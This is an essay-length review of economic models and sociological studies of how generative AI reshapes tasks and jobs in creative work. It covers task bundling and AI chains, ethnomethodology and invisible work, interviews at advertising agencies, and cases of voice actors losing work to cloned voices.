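Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of a job. In their model, AI can help a worker with a task or do it autonomously while the worker does the rest. If separating the task costs little, the job is a weak bundle of tasks and becomes narrower. The worker is then likely to lose out if lower prices don't increase demand much. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't easily be separated, so AI makes the worker more productive without removing them from the job.

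In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle of tasks might be strong. The firm may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need, so it would have to keep switching between the AI and a person. Doing one task may make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. It may be hard to tell who caused a bad result, so clients want one person to be responsible for all of it.

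An art director's job has all three features. Clients change their minds halfway through, the person who attended the meeting understands the brief better, and someone has to answer for the advertisement. A freelance illustrator's commission is usually easier to separate. The agency already buys the picture from outside and writes a brief for it, and it can give much the same brief to an image generator. Strong bundles may therefore protect employees more than they protect freelancers.

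Garicano's own evidence shows that an occupation can survive and still lose most of its jobs. Employment of US travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average to 99 per cent by 2025. Garicano attributes the rise to the machine taking over the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part. Some of the rise could also come from lower-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody got a pay rise.

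*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. An art director who generates rough sketches with AI may keep a good job while the agency stops hiring juniors to draw them.

Bundles can also weaken, and according to a summary of this research by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, this unbundling is the greater threat to workers. If AI makes coordination easy, it will take over more of the work and leave little of the original jobs.

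### AI chains

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the division of labour. The October 2026 version treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which can be manual, augmented (AI does the work and a person checks it) or automated.

Automation happens only within an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last result. The worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds, so the expected human time is:

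time for one attempt and check ÷ the success rates of all the steps multiplied together

Suppose a designer has to make a background picture, place the client's product in it and adapt the result to several formats. AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at placing the product and 95 per cent of the time at each of the other two steps. Each attempt takes the designer an hour, including the check. The designer could place the product by hand in 1.1 hours but would need much longer for either of the other steps.

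| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designer places the product, AI does the rest | 1/0.95 + 1.1 + 1/0.95 | 3.2 |
| AI does every step, designer checks each one | 1/0.95 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.95 | 3.4 |
| One AI chain, designer checks the end | 1/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) | 1.4 |

Getting AI to place the product takes 1.25 hours on average, longer than the designer needs to do it by hand. In the standard task model, the designer would therefore keep this step. But doing it by hand breaks the chain of AI steps and adds another check, so the firm saves more than half the time by giving the step to AI.

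The gap can be large even when AI is unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time, yet a chain of three steps takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to the human or the AI, whichever does it faster alone.

These savings depend on the final check taking no longer for three AI steps than for one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain could need more checking, but argue that chaining would still save time if the increase were small. In the design example, the chain would be faster than the arrangement with the manual step as long as each attempt and check took less than about 2.3 hours. A designer who had to search every format for a distorted label could easily take that long.

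The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider a sequence with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. A person needs 8 units of time for each suitable step. AI needs 6 per attempt and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so it averages 8.6 and isn't worth using for one step by itself. If the suitable steps are scattered among the others, which the paper calls fragmentation, people do everything and the total is 28 units. If the suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

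An agency's procedures can fragment work that AI might otherwise do in one run. If a client wants to approve the sketch, the colours and the finished picture, a person has to review the work between steps. Removing those approvals could save more labour than a better image generator would.

Chains can also make the effects of AI arrive suddenly. In the paper's two-step example, AI quality is a number between 0 and 1. As quality rises from 0.80 to 0.92, the time needed falls only from 11 units to about 10.3. At slightly higher quality, it becomes worthwhile to chain the two steps, and by 0.98 the time has fallen to about 5.1 units. A researcher who visited the firm before that change could accurately describe a stable division of labour and still have little idea that the change was coming.

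### Hand-offs between workers

Over a longer period, firms can also change who does which tasks. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's hourly wage covers every skill the job requires, even when the worker is using only one of them. This gives firms a reason to split work among specialists. But each split requires a hand-off, in which one worker explains what they have done and the next works out how to continue.

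In the paper's example with three tasks, hiring a specialist for each is cheapest if hand-offs take no time. If they do take time, combining the first two tasks in one job becomes slightly cheaper, at 18 compared with 18.5. How long a hand-off takes depends on where the work is split. A finished design is fairly easy to pass on, but someone who takes over a half-finished one has to reconstruct what the other person had in mind.

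If AI reduces the skill that a task needs, a firm can combine that task with others more cheaply. AI can also make it cheaper to split work between people, by writing the notes that one worker passes to the next. The model therefore doesn't predict whether the jobs of copywriter and art director will merge or divide into narrower ones.

### Testing the chain model

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-term part of their model with two collections of work descriptions. O\*NET, a US government database, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations but doesn't put them in order, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the most likely sequence. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, and practitioners recorded the order of the steps. The researchers used Anthropic's usage data to label which tasks people give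 to AI.

In both collections, AI tasks appeared next to each other more often than in randomly shuffled sequences. Runs of consecutive AI tasks were short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. The usage data were published in 2025, before today's agents, so runs are probably longer now.

In O\*NET, a task was also more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was. The difference was about 11 percentage points, or 4 to 6 points after adjusting for differences between occupations or types of activity. With those adjustments, tasks two places away made no detectable difference, which is some evidence that position matters and that the result doesn't simply come from some occupations using more AI. This test relies entirely on the task order GPT-5-mini supplied, because the business processes had too few comparable steps.

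The results for fragmentation were mixed. In the business processes, AI was used less where the steps suited to it were scattered, but the effect was not statistically significant in O\*NET. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect is easier to detect where people recorded the real order of the steps. That is plausible, but the business processes are a narrow selection of work, and the researchers had to transfer the AI labels for these steps from similar O\*NET tasks. Only 4 per cent of the steps were labelled as done with AI.

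The researchers tried ten other prompts and compared the language model's sequences with recorded ones, and the language model recovered much of the real order. A more serious gap is that the tests combine augmented and automated steps, because the usage labels don't match the economic model's definitions. The tests show that AI tasks cluster, but not whether anyone checked the work between them. The findings are also correlations, so they don't establish that one AI step causes a firm to automate the next.

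### What the models take as given

All these models start with tasks or steps that somebody has already identified, and Demirer and colleagues say that they hold the set of steps fixed. A fixed set leaves out new steps, such as the one the creative team in Adobe's interviews added when it began testing its ideas against AI for originality. In a comment quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that most people couldn't divide their own job into tasks that, if automated, would automate the whole job. Other people's jobs seem easier to divide because we know less about them.

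The models also assume that what counts as acceptable output is already settled. In the chain formula, success has a fixed probability, and the person checking can tell when the output is a success. In an agency, colleagues may disagree about whether a picture is good enough, and the client may change the brief after seeing it.

Suppose a stricter client in the design example accepts the AI's placement of the product only 30 per cent of the time, instead of 80. The chain now takes 3.7 hours, while the designer could place the product by hand and finish in 3.2. The designer therefore keeps that step, even though the AI system hasn't changed.

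## How sociologists study the division of labour at work

Managers, like economists, divide work into lists of steps, using organisation charts, job descriptions and procedures. Sociologists who spend time in workplaces find that people also have to decide, as they work, what a step requires that day, whose job it is and when it's finished.

The organisational researcher Beth Bechky spent a year at a Silicon Valley company that made equipment for the semiconductor industry, where she sometimes helped to build the machines. *Latitude or Latent Control?* (Bechky and Chung, 2018) describes the official procedure, in which engineers drew each new machine, technicians built the first few and corrected the drawings, and assemblers built the rest exactly as drawn. Managers kept repeating the phrase "build to the print".

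Most assemblers rarely looked at the prints, which were hard to read and sometimes wrong. Instead, they watched the technicians or copied a machine that a technician was working on. When a technician showed an assembler how to fit O-ring seals, another technician said that she was "telling him things that you can't put on the documentation".

People in this factory knew which group was responsible for what, as the chart showed, and they worked hard to keep the drawings accurate. But the official system depended partly on advice and checking that it didn't include. A company that automated assembly from the drawings alone would probably have built some faulty machines.

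### Instructions that are never complete

Clarke and Joffe's criticism of the replacement debate comes from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the methods people use to make their activities orderly and understandable to one another. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, took a doctorate at Harvard under Talcott Parsons, a leading social theorist of the time, and met regularly with the philosopher Alfred Schütz. According to vom Lehn's *Ethnomethodology* (2017), Garfinkel decided that neither man's theory was suited to studying how people organise everyday life in practice.

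Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) includes research on how a psychiatric clinic in Los Angeles selected and handled its patients. Graduate students went through patients' folders and filled in a coding sheet for each, following written instructions. The folders never quite fitted the categories. To decide what an entry must mean, the students relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the coding was supposed to reveal.

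More detailed instructions wouldn't have solved this, because someone would have had to interpret those too. Clarke and Joffe apply Garfinkel's phrase for this general problem, the "irredeemable incompleteness of instructions", to prompts. It applies equally to an agency's brief. "Keep it friendly" means one thing for a toy shop and another for a funeral director, and if a client writes a page explaining the difference, the agency will still have questions about that explanation.

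Garfinkel's other main term, accountable, means that people do their work in ways that others can recognise, and if necessary defend, as competent. It doesn't have the everyday sense of taking the blame. The clinic's folders were full of gaps, and a statistician would have called them bad records, but Garfinkel argued that the staff had good reasons for the gaps. They wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic and might one day need to show that it had treated a patient properly. Short notes were enough for that because these colleagues could fill in the rest later, while fuller notes took time and could cause trouble.

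Whether a record is good depends on who will read it and why, and the same is true of an AI chain's output.

### Plans as resources

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied similar ideas to computers in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She worked at Xerox, where researchers had built a help system to guide people through complicated photocopying jobs. The system had a plan for each job and treated whatever the user did as a step in that plan. Suchman filmed pairs of first-time users as they talked, guessed and changed their minds. The machine could detect only a few things, such as a button press or an open cover. If a mistake produced the same signal as a correct action, the machine displayed the next instruction and the users continued without noticing.

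Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource people use while they act, not a program that determines what they do. For example, a canoeist can study rapids from above and plan a route down the left side. Once in the water, the canoeist steers by the current, but the plan has still helped put the canoe in a good starting position.

Film crews use schedules in this way. Bechky also observed the crews of two feature films, a music video and a commercial, who received a new schedule for each day's shooting. When a lead actor on one film caught flu, the production manager asked what it would cost to stop early, checked the insurance, and worked out with colleagues which other scenes they could shoot that afternoon.

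Current AI can detect more than the copier Suchman studied could. An AI agent can interpret a muddled request and revise its own plan halfway through. Suchman's point about plans is still relevant, though, because an agent starts from a request someone made before the difficulties appeared.

### Articulation work

Anselm Strauss belonged to a different school of sociology from Garfinkel, one more interested in how people negotiate. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) used "articulation" to mean joining parts together, as in an articulated lorry. Articulation work is the effort of fitting separate tasks and people together so that the whole project gets done.

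One of Strauss's examples is a mountain-climbing expedition. The team has to buy equipment, study the route, keep accounts and deal with publicity as well as climb. Avoiding accidents alone requires the right gloves, a survey of the terrain, someone who can read the local weather, and a willingness to rearrange everybody's duties when conditions change. A team could do each task well and still fail because the tasks were badly timed, for example if the gloves arrived after the climbers had left.

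Everyone does a little coordinating, and some people do it as an official part of their job. Others do it without recognition. Strauss gives the example of secretaries on research projects, whom colleagues regard as invaluable but seldom praise.

Strauss also draws on research by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star into a large AI research programme of the 1980s. The programme's leader gave the scientists a lot of freedom. A scientist would carve out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it to the main project. The finished piece could be hard to fit back in, and by then it might also have changed what the project was about.

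Demirer and colleagues include some of this effort in their economic model as the time a hand-off takes, which a firm can plan for. Strauss was more concerned with unplanned problems, when people have to improvise first and reorganise later. An estimate of AI's savings that adds up the hours for each task will miss these episodes, though only a study that timed them could show whether they amount to minutes or weeks.

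### The view from one desk

Anderson, Sharrock and Hughes (1990), in *The Division of Labour*, drew on research at the head office of a fast-food company and in the operations room of the London air traffic control centre. They argued that people who have to explain their jobs readily describe them as parts of an organised whole, but during the working day they experience the division of labour as a stream of separate tasks. One task has to be done now, another can wait, and a third depends on somebody else finishing first.

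Later writers call this view egological because it starts from the position of one worker, the "I", who asks what is theirs to do and whom it affects. Hughes and other colleagues later described how controllers at the London centre used paper strips, one for each flight. A controller who spotted a possible problem could push a strip slightly out of line in its rack, and anyone else at the desk would see that the flight needed attention. The controller was handling the flight and helping a colleague in the same action.

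In this account, people still use the official chart to get things done. Anderson and colleagues drew on the sociologist Egon Bittner, who called one such use a "gambit of compliance", in which people respect a rule while finding in it the means to do whatever the situation requires. Leslie, an engineer at the factory Bechky studied, had a customer's deadline to meet and unfinished drawings. The parts list needed official approval before anyone could order the parts. Leslie decided to submit the list without the drawings and mark the drawings as preliminary, since only colleagues needed to see them at that stage. This complied with the procedure and gave the engineers more time.

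### Invisible work

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is visible or invisible in itself. We notice work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators that count differ from place to place. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to the journal issue that carried the article, summarises three ways in which work can become invisible. People may treat the worker as a non-person, as some employers treat domestic servants. They may see the worker but take the work for granted, as often happens with nurses. Or managers may look only at figures that leave out both the worker and the work.

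Nardi's introduction also describes research by Michael Muller on telephone operators at the American company US West. Managers considered directory enquiries routine, and designers built a partly automated system around a standard call. But callers often had only a vague idea of what they needed, and operators had to work it out with them. Muller's team studied this work, then changed how the system divided each call between machine and operator. Customers and operators preferred the new version to the first prototype, and it saved time on each enquiry.

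That is good evidence that describing hidden work can improve technology. It's less reassuring for the operators, since a company that needs less time for each call may need fewer operators.

Being useful doesn't protect workers whose work is invisible. Apple closed its well-regarded company library during budget cuts in 1997. In a last attempt to save it, staff showed it to a senior executive, who asked whether the engineers shouldn't already know all this. Nardi believes Apple closed the library partly because executives couldn't see what the librarians did. The closure shows that an employer can cut hidden work whether or not anything can replace it, even though researchers sometimes present such work as a reason machines can't replace people.

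Making the work visible also has risks. Nardi notes that people sometimes need freedom to smooth over a disagreement or quietly rearrange their day, and that Star and Strauss expected new technology to let employers monitor even highly skilled creative work.

### Creative work before generative AI

The sociologist Howard Becker made a related argument about art in *Art Worlds* (1982). He begins with the novelist Anthony Trollope, who paid an old groom an extra £5 a year to wake him and bring coffee so that he could start writing at half past five. Trollope thought he might owe more of his success to the groom than to anyone else. Becker argues that artists also depend on the people who make paint, print books, build theatres, write reviews and buy tickets. If one of them stops cooperating, the artist can usually find another way to work, but the result will be different.

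Art worlds also have conventions about which of these people counts as the artist. A photographer who leaves the printing to a laboratory is still the photographer, and the printer is what Becker calls support personnel. If a machine takes over the printing, the photographs still carry the photographer's name. Counting only photographers would therefore miss the change in employment.

Film crews are useful for studying how people maintain such roles because most crews work together for only a few days or months. In *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (2006), Bechky found that crew members taught each other what a role involved by thanking people enthusiastically, correcting them politely and joking about their jobs. On the set of a low-budget horror film, a sound mixer asked a camera assistant to hold up the board with the scene number every time the camera rolled. Handling the board was the camera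 assistant's job, but people in other departments needed it to do their own work.

Some of the work on the same film was not in any plan. For example, the actresses asked why their characters would fetch a lock pick for a door with no keyhole. The director agreed they had a point, and a member of the property department started making a keyhole. The director then asked for candles in the hallway, and within moments the boom operator, who held the microphone, was helping to relay the request to the right person by walkie-talkie and specify the kind of candle.

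This informal system also affected who got paid work. Senior crew watched for juniors who took the initiative, and people who refused tasks risked losing future jobs. The studio left most of this coordination to the crew, whereas the equipment company hardly acknowledged that its workers coordinated anything beyond the official procedure. In Bechky and Chung's account, how openly people can coordinate informally therefore depends on the employer.

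Before the study with Joffe, Clarke had studied advertising in this way in a 2015 paper, *The Work of Mad Men that Makes the Methods of Math Men Work*, which examined how advertising workers used statistics to decide whom a campaign should address. As Clarke and Joffe summarise it, the workers interpreted the figures using knowledge from their own workplace, including what they thought the client expected. Those expectations affected the choice of audience and the message. Suppose the software picks out men over sixty as a supermarket's best prospects, but the team knows the client wants to seem younger. The team may choose a different group and then have to explain why the figures support it.

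Clarke's 2019 study followed teams as they developed ideas for digital advertising. Account staff brought the client's needs into the discussion by responding to direct requests and anticipating what the client would care about, so the client could influence the design without being in the room. Clarke and Joffe compare this with earlier work by Sharrock and Anderson, who described designers reasoning about an imagined user and called that user a "scenic feature" of the design. These studies make it harder to dismiss the argument about AI as a defensive reaction by creative workers, because advertising teams were already turning a computer's confident output into something a client would accept years before they had chatbots.

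### What the method can establish

Ethnomethodologists try to describe a particular piece of work in enough detail to show how people do it. In *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice*, Crabtree quotes Garfinkel on the "missing interactional what", Harvey Sacks's phrase for what studies of organisations leave out. Garfinkel's example was Becker's early research on dance musicians, which covered their careers and dislike of audiences but not how they managed to play music together.

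A single well-observed case can disprove a general claim. Bechky's year in a factory showed that assemblers don't always work from the drawings. But we can't infer from one case how many other factories are like it. Clarke and Joffe likewise don't claim that their interviews show a general truth about creative workers. Researchers can use this method to explain in detail why a task needs human judgement, but not to estimate how many people the task needs or how many an agency will employ next year.

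In *From Artefacts to Infrastructures*, Monteiro, Pollock and colleagues raise a related objection to research on computers and cooperative work, calling many of its studies "localist" because they cover one setting for a limited time. This seriously limits what such studies can show about replacement, where the losses may build up over years and fall on people outside the firm. A researcher could follow freelancers from one client to the next, but that would take more time and access than a study of one office over a few months.

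### Power, ownership and pay

A more political objection comes from labour process theory, which studies how employers turn the time they buy into profitable work. It began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that managers gain control by separating the planning of work from its execution. They find out how skilled workers do a job, divide it into simpler tasks and hire lower-paid workers for most of them. On this view, describing how skilfully workers cope with a new machine leaves out who bought it, who can dismiss whom, and who keeps the money it saves.

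The skill can even help the employer. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory, described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how operators treated their piece-rate targets as a game. The game relieved their boredom and got them to work hard without much supervision. A labour process theorist could say something similar about film crews, whose concern for their reputations keeps productions on schedule at little cost to the studio. Bechky and Chung acknowledge more generally that managers may grant workers only an appearance of autonomy because it keeps them productive and less likely to leave.

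Yrjö Engeström, who edited the invisible-work issue with Nardi, criticised studies of people's actions in a particular situation for leaving out what drives people in their work and how a whole organisation changes.

Ethnomethodologists reply that they accept that power exists and look for it where the people they study have to deal with it. They object to deciding in advance that a scene is about control. Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, addresses one version of the complaint, that these studies omit "the organization". For an ethnomethodologist, an organisation's rules and hierarchy exist in what people do with them. On one film, a vice-president of the studio offered to join a phone call to make sure a script supervisor understood that the studio needed a figure for completed pages. An observer can see who had authority over whom without a theory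 of capitalism. Strauss, from the neighbouring school, went further and listed manipulation and coercion among the ways people get others' work to fit with their own.

This is a good answer when someone uses power in front of the researcher. It's much weaker when a finance director cuts the freelance budget and the remaining staff never mention it. An ethnomethodologist could study the budget meeting and learn how the director justified the cut, but the illustrators who lost commissions wouldn't be at that meeting either. Labour process theorists are more likely to look for those illustrators. But they can't assume that the work will get done with fewer people just because an owner wants to pay fewer. To find out, they would have to watch the staff who remain.

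## What interviews in creative agencies found

Between April and August 2024, Clarke and Joffe remotely interviewed 17 people still working at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada. The interviews lasted from about 20 minutes to an hour, and the results were published in May 2025 as *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation*. Six interviewees worked in creative direction, five in art direction, and two each in strategy, account management and production. One of the authors worked at Google, which sells generative AI and would benefit from a finding that AI needs skilled people around it. ChatGPT and Photoshop, which come up repeatedly in the interviews, belong to other companies.

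Clarke and Joffe wanted to know how people reasoned when they gave one task to AI and kept another for themselves, dealt with a bad result, or tried to get colleagues and clients to accept a draft.

### Prompting as delegation

Clarke and Joffe treat writing a prompt as a kind of delegation, because people often start by telling the AI whose job to do. One art director asked it to be a 35-year-old pharmaceutical writer, and a researcher treated ChatGPT as an underpaid first-year analyst. Naming a role can change the style of the answer, but it also reflects how far the user trusts the AI. For example, a sensible manager gives a first-year analyst routine work and checks the figures before a client sees them.

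A copywriter thought of ChatGPT as an assistant. When a phrase was too sophisticated, or not sophisticated enough, he asked for another version. Clarke and Joffe interpret this as a sign that he had learned he couldn't rely on ChatGPT to judge style, so he judged it himself.

One creative director told the chatbot to pretend to be a 35-year-old marketing executive at the client's company. Sometimes he switched to the consumer who would see the advertisement because, he said, the client and the consumer want different things. He then gave the chatbot feedback in that role, for example that one draft was trying too hard to sound like Generation Z, or that another was so dry that it needed some of that personality back. He compared the chatbot to a junior writer "who is just brute force creating a bunch of copy". At the end he picked out the phrases he liked, combined them and rewrote the rest.

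At an agency meeting, the account manager and the strategist would normally argue for these two sides, but this director could rehearse their disagreement alone. His description doesn't show whether that would lead to a better meeting or to one fewer meeting. It also can't show whether the imaginary executive reacted as the real one would have.

Clarke and Joffe mention in passing that the AI was working "in place of a junior copywriter/intern". If the director would otherwise have asked a junior for those drafts, a junior lost some work, and the example shows replacement as well as delegation.

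### Repairing the role

A designer who retouched photographs found that AI couldn't handle cotton flowers. "They just turn into sludge", she said, and further attempts made them worse. Over twelve months she had learned which words produced errors in Photoshop. AI now saved her a lot of time on bad shadows, rips and perforations, and she stepped in where it fell short. Clarke and Joffe call her response to these failures "repair", which can mean correcting an unsuitable output or changing what one trusts the AI to do.

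She drew that line using her knowledge of design and of what would be good enough for the task, as no job description specified it. Someone with less experience might have accepted the sludge or given up on the tool.

Her account suggests a large saving in labour, even with the repairs. She could do more good retouching "without extra weeks or extra people", and the extra people would presumably have been other retouchers. She also got better at prompting, so an agency that timed the corrections in its first month with a tool could overestimate how long they would take a year later. The problem with the flowers dates from 2024, and a newer model may draw them well. She would then have to change again which tasks she gives the model, and might have fewer left to do herself.

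### What clients will accept

A draft can be accurate and well written but still impossible to send. While using ChatGPT to write a promotional case study involving a grocery chain, the copywriter kept thinking about the chain's legal department, which would object to almost anything he said about the company. Although the lawyers had no part in the drafting, he resorted to "roundabout ways" of putting things and took out details that might cause trouble. This is release work, the checking and justifying that an AI-assisted draft needs before it can go to a client or the public.

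Other rules concerned the use of AI itself. The copywriter said people had to disclose AI use once they were producing the actual work, but not when pitching an idea. A creative producer had signed a document about using AI to generate text. An executive creative director used an image generator for simple pictures, such as an orange on a blue background, and often included AI pictures in pitches, but said none had reached consumers.

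An art director's agency sent every client its AI policy before starting work. Some clients were happy for the agency to use AI to develop ideas but didn't want it in the finished product. The agency didn't want AI in the finished product either, because that went against its idea of "human value add". So the division of work between people and AI depended partly on what the agency could charge for, and a better image generator wouldn't necessarily change it.

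The same art director described a stigma within agencies against doing a colleague's work uninvited, saying that people "don't want to mow anyone else's lawn". An art director who gets copy from a chatbot comes close to doing the copywriter's job.

Rules like these protect some paid work. They may also last longer than technical faults, since an art director in Adobe's interviews described a very similar limit in 2026. But a client can easily drop a rule, and a photographer whose commission depended on it could then lose the work even if the technology hasn't changed.

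### Recipes and templates

Some agencies had turned a result that worked once into something they could reuse. Clarke and Joffe call this "interpretive templatized trust", meaning that people adapt reusable AI material to a particular client in a way that makes the client comfortable relying on it.

The executive creative director had a client who was selling a new consumer product and didn't want to pay for a monthly photo shoot. The agency put together starting images, prompts to use with them, and a saved sequence of steps for Adobe's Firefly and Photoshop. The client's own creative staff could then make new pictures each month by following what the director called "that little recipe".

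Clarke and Joffe connect this with trust because clients are often nervous about handing their brand to outsiders, and a recipe lets them take back control of some of the work. Another art director showed AI-generated pictures to clients very early so that they could see what the team was imagining. She thought this gave them more confidence in the agency.

Clarke and Joffe think the technology in these cases automates some tasks but not the work of making the templates succeed. That seems right, because somebody had to choose the seed images, and the client's staff still have to tell a good new picture from a bad one.

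But the agency does most of this work once, and the recipe then saves time every month. Suppose each monthly shoot would take 60 hours of people's time, while the recipe takes 100 hours to create and the client's staff spend 10 hours a month using it. Twelve shoots would take 720 hours. The recipe takes 220 hours in its first year, including the time to create it, and 120 in its second. Those figures include all the careful human work that Clarke and Joffe describe, and that work makes the shoots unnecessary. The photographer loses the shoots, the agency may lose repeat business, and the client's staff gain a monthly task.

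### From "technology alone" to jobs

Clarke and Joffe conclude from their cases that the work people described "cannot be accomplished by technology alone", so arguments about augmentation and replacement cannot fully prepare us for AI in the workplace.

This holds up as a claim about description. A manager who had read only forecasts that AI will replace or augment designers would be badly prepared for the first project. They wouldn't know from those forecasts who should check the pictures, when to tell the client about AI or what the lawyers will reject.

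The premise establishes only that some human work will remain, not that few jobs will be lost. An employer may need fewer people long before AI can do everything, as with Brynjolfsson's radiologists. The remaining work could be a tenth of what there was or nine-tenths, and different people might end up doing it.

Clarke and Joffe call the replacement and augmentation narratives "simplistic" and warn managers about false hopes of full automation. A reader could easily take comfort from this, though Clarke and Joffe never say outright that few jobs will go. Even without full automation, an agency could halve its freelance budget while keeping a person on every project.

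Someone estimating job losses could still use the study to decide which tasks to time, such as rewriting a case study for a legal department that hasn't seen it yet.

### The store voices

One of Clarke and Joffe's cases is a good test of their argument. A third creative director worked for an agency that makes the recorded messages people hear in supermarkets and pharmacies. Each store has a familiar voice, usually one person's, and brands that advertise there often choose it because it makes their message feel less like an advertisement. The agency had used AI to closely copy the voices of all its retail clients.

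This began as an experiment about a year and a half before the interview. By the time of the interview, the agency did half its work with the copied voices, and turnaround had fallen from 14 to 21 days to two or three. The director explained that there was "no human required".

He added that the team makes sure there are pauses and breaths. So people were still checking the result, and for them this was augmentation, not automation, but a person was no longer needed in the recording booth.

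#### Who was replaced

The voice actors seem the most likely to have lost work, but Clarke and Joffe didn't interview them. If the agency made 100 messages a year before the experiment and actors recorded them all, it would have to make 200 now for the actors to record as many as before. The director gave no sign that orders had doubled. The turnaround figures don't measure lost work either, because the agency may have spent many of those 14 to 21 days waiting for an actor or a studio to be free.

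The effect on the actors depends largely on their contracts, and it isn't known whether they agreed to the copies or were paid for them. An agreement between the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, a platform for digital voice replicas in advertising, shows what consent could involve. Performers set their own price above a union minimum, can refuse categories of advertisement they dislike, and can leave, in which case Narrativ must delete the replica and the recordings used to make it. Actors with similar terms would lose recording sessions but could keep some of the income.

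Others have had no such terms. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Voiceover Actor Loses Contract After Voice Is Cloned* (2026) describes how Thomas Burt, halfway through a contract, learned that the client had fed his recordings into an AI model and no longer needed him. Burt had once earned six figures a year. His turnover fell by 40 per cent in 2024, and by February 2026 it was down 90 per cent and he was selling storage to pay the rent. This is one man's account, and the decline he blames on AI may have had other causes too. But interviews with the client's remaining staff would probably not have revealed any of this.

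Interviewing voice actors would help, but some of them don't know what happened either, and the agency's invoices would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. The US National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) collected 1,379 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2026), mostly through social media and its own contact list, so people worried about AI may be overrepresented. Asked how they found out they had been replaced, some said the client had told them and some had come across a synthetic version of their own voice. For others, as NAVA summarises it, the work stopped with little or no notice. An actor in that position can't easily tell whether the client switched to AI, found someone cheaper or ran out of money.

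#### Who was helped

The agency could take on more jobs and deliver them sooner, and brands got a familiar voice within days. It is unclear how long the agency will keep this advantage. *Mood Media unveils AI Messaging Copilot for instant in-store audio creation* (Gülen, 2025) describes a product that lets retailers write scripts with AI and combine them with professional voice talent to produce messages in minutes. Retailers that can do this themselves may not want to wait two or three days for an agency, and the agency staff AI helped in 2024 could be the next to lose work.

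Demand for store audio seems to be growing. Retail Dive reported that the discount chain Dollar General was adding an audio system to about 6,000 more shops, which would bring its total to 12,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But the system can generate advertisements with AI, so a chain could double its audio without booking an actor.

#### Who gained new work

At the agency, somebody had to build the copied voices and adjust the breathing. The director didn't mention hiring anyone for this, and existing staff may have taken on the work.

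A dispute at ScotRail, Scotland's main train operator, shows how new work can go to someone other than the person who lost out. In the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter says that ScotRail's AI announcer, Iona, came from recordings she made in 2021 for the technology firm ReadSpeaker. She says she understood they were for accessibility and e-learning software. She objected to "competing with a robotic version of yourself" and offered to record the announcements in person. ReadSpeaker said it had already dealt with her concerns through her lawyer, and ScotRail said it had no plans to remove the voice.

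ScotRail began replacing it with another AI voice later in 2025. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, identifies the new speaker as Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee who already made station announcements. ScotRail chose her from eight colleagues who recorded samples. Rail Technology Magazine's *From Paisley to Platforms* reports that she recorded hundreds of words, phrases and station names in 18 studio sessions.

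That work existed only because of AI. ScotRail won't need to repeat it for each new message, since the system can now say things Sloan never recorded. The operator said it used an automated voice for control, consistency and the ability to change announcements at short notice, none of which required a professional voice actor.

The store voices are therefore evidence for both sides. Clarke and Joffe are right that the agency's staff had to fit the copied voices to each client and make them sound natural, and the phrase "no human required" hides this work. But their argument gives no reason to think the voice actors kept their income. They acknowledge that the study covers only the agency's perspective and recommend that future research include more of the people affected.

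### What people say about their own control

The study also relies on what people said about their work, and nobody observed them doing it. A copywriter might be able to explain how he corrects ChatGPT's tone but not remember how often he accepts its first draft. Interviewees may also have liked comparing AI to a junior assistant because it presented them as the boss.

Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026), in *Who's driving?*, tried to measure whether creative professionals overstate their control. They used 125 interviews that Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer and then published. Several participants had described handing over a great deal to AI and then said things like "I am fully in charge". The researchers broke the transcripts into short phrases and labelled the common ones as showing human or AI agency. Phrases about AI dominated when people described their process, and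 phrases about human decisions returned when the interviewer asked who was driving the process.

That pattern is weak evidence of self-deception. People tend to talk about AI when asked how it fits into their process, and about decisions when asked who makes them. Under the labels used, "I use AI" also counted as AI agency, although a photographer who says "I use a flash" isn't crediting the flash with the picture.

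The researchers then asked nine creative professionals to score AI's contribution to each project without seeing what the participant had said about control. The average scores were 32 for ideation, meaning the path from the first idea to the finished work, and 24 for authorship. One photographer had used Photoshop's AI to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, which took 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, but the assessor gave AI 90 on both measures. The client had asked for the tape and the heart, though, so most of the ideation doesn't seem to have come from either AI or the photographer.

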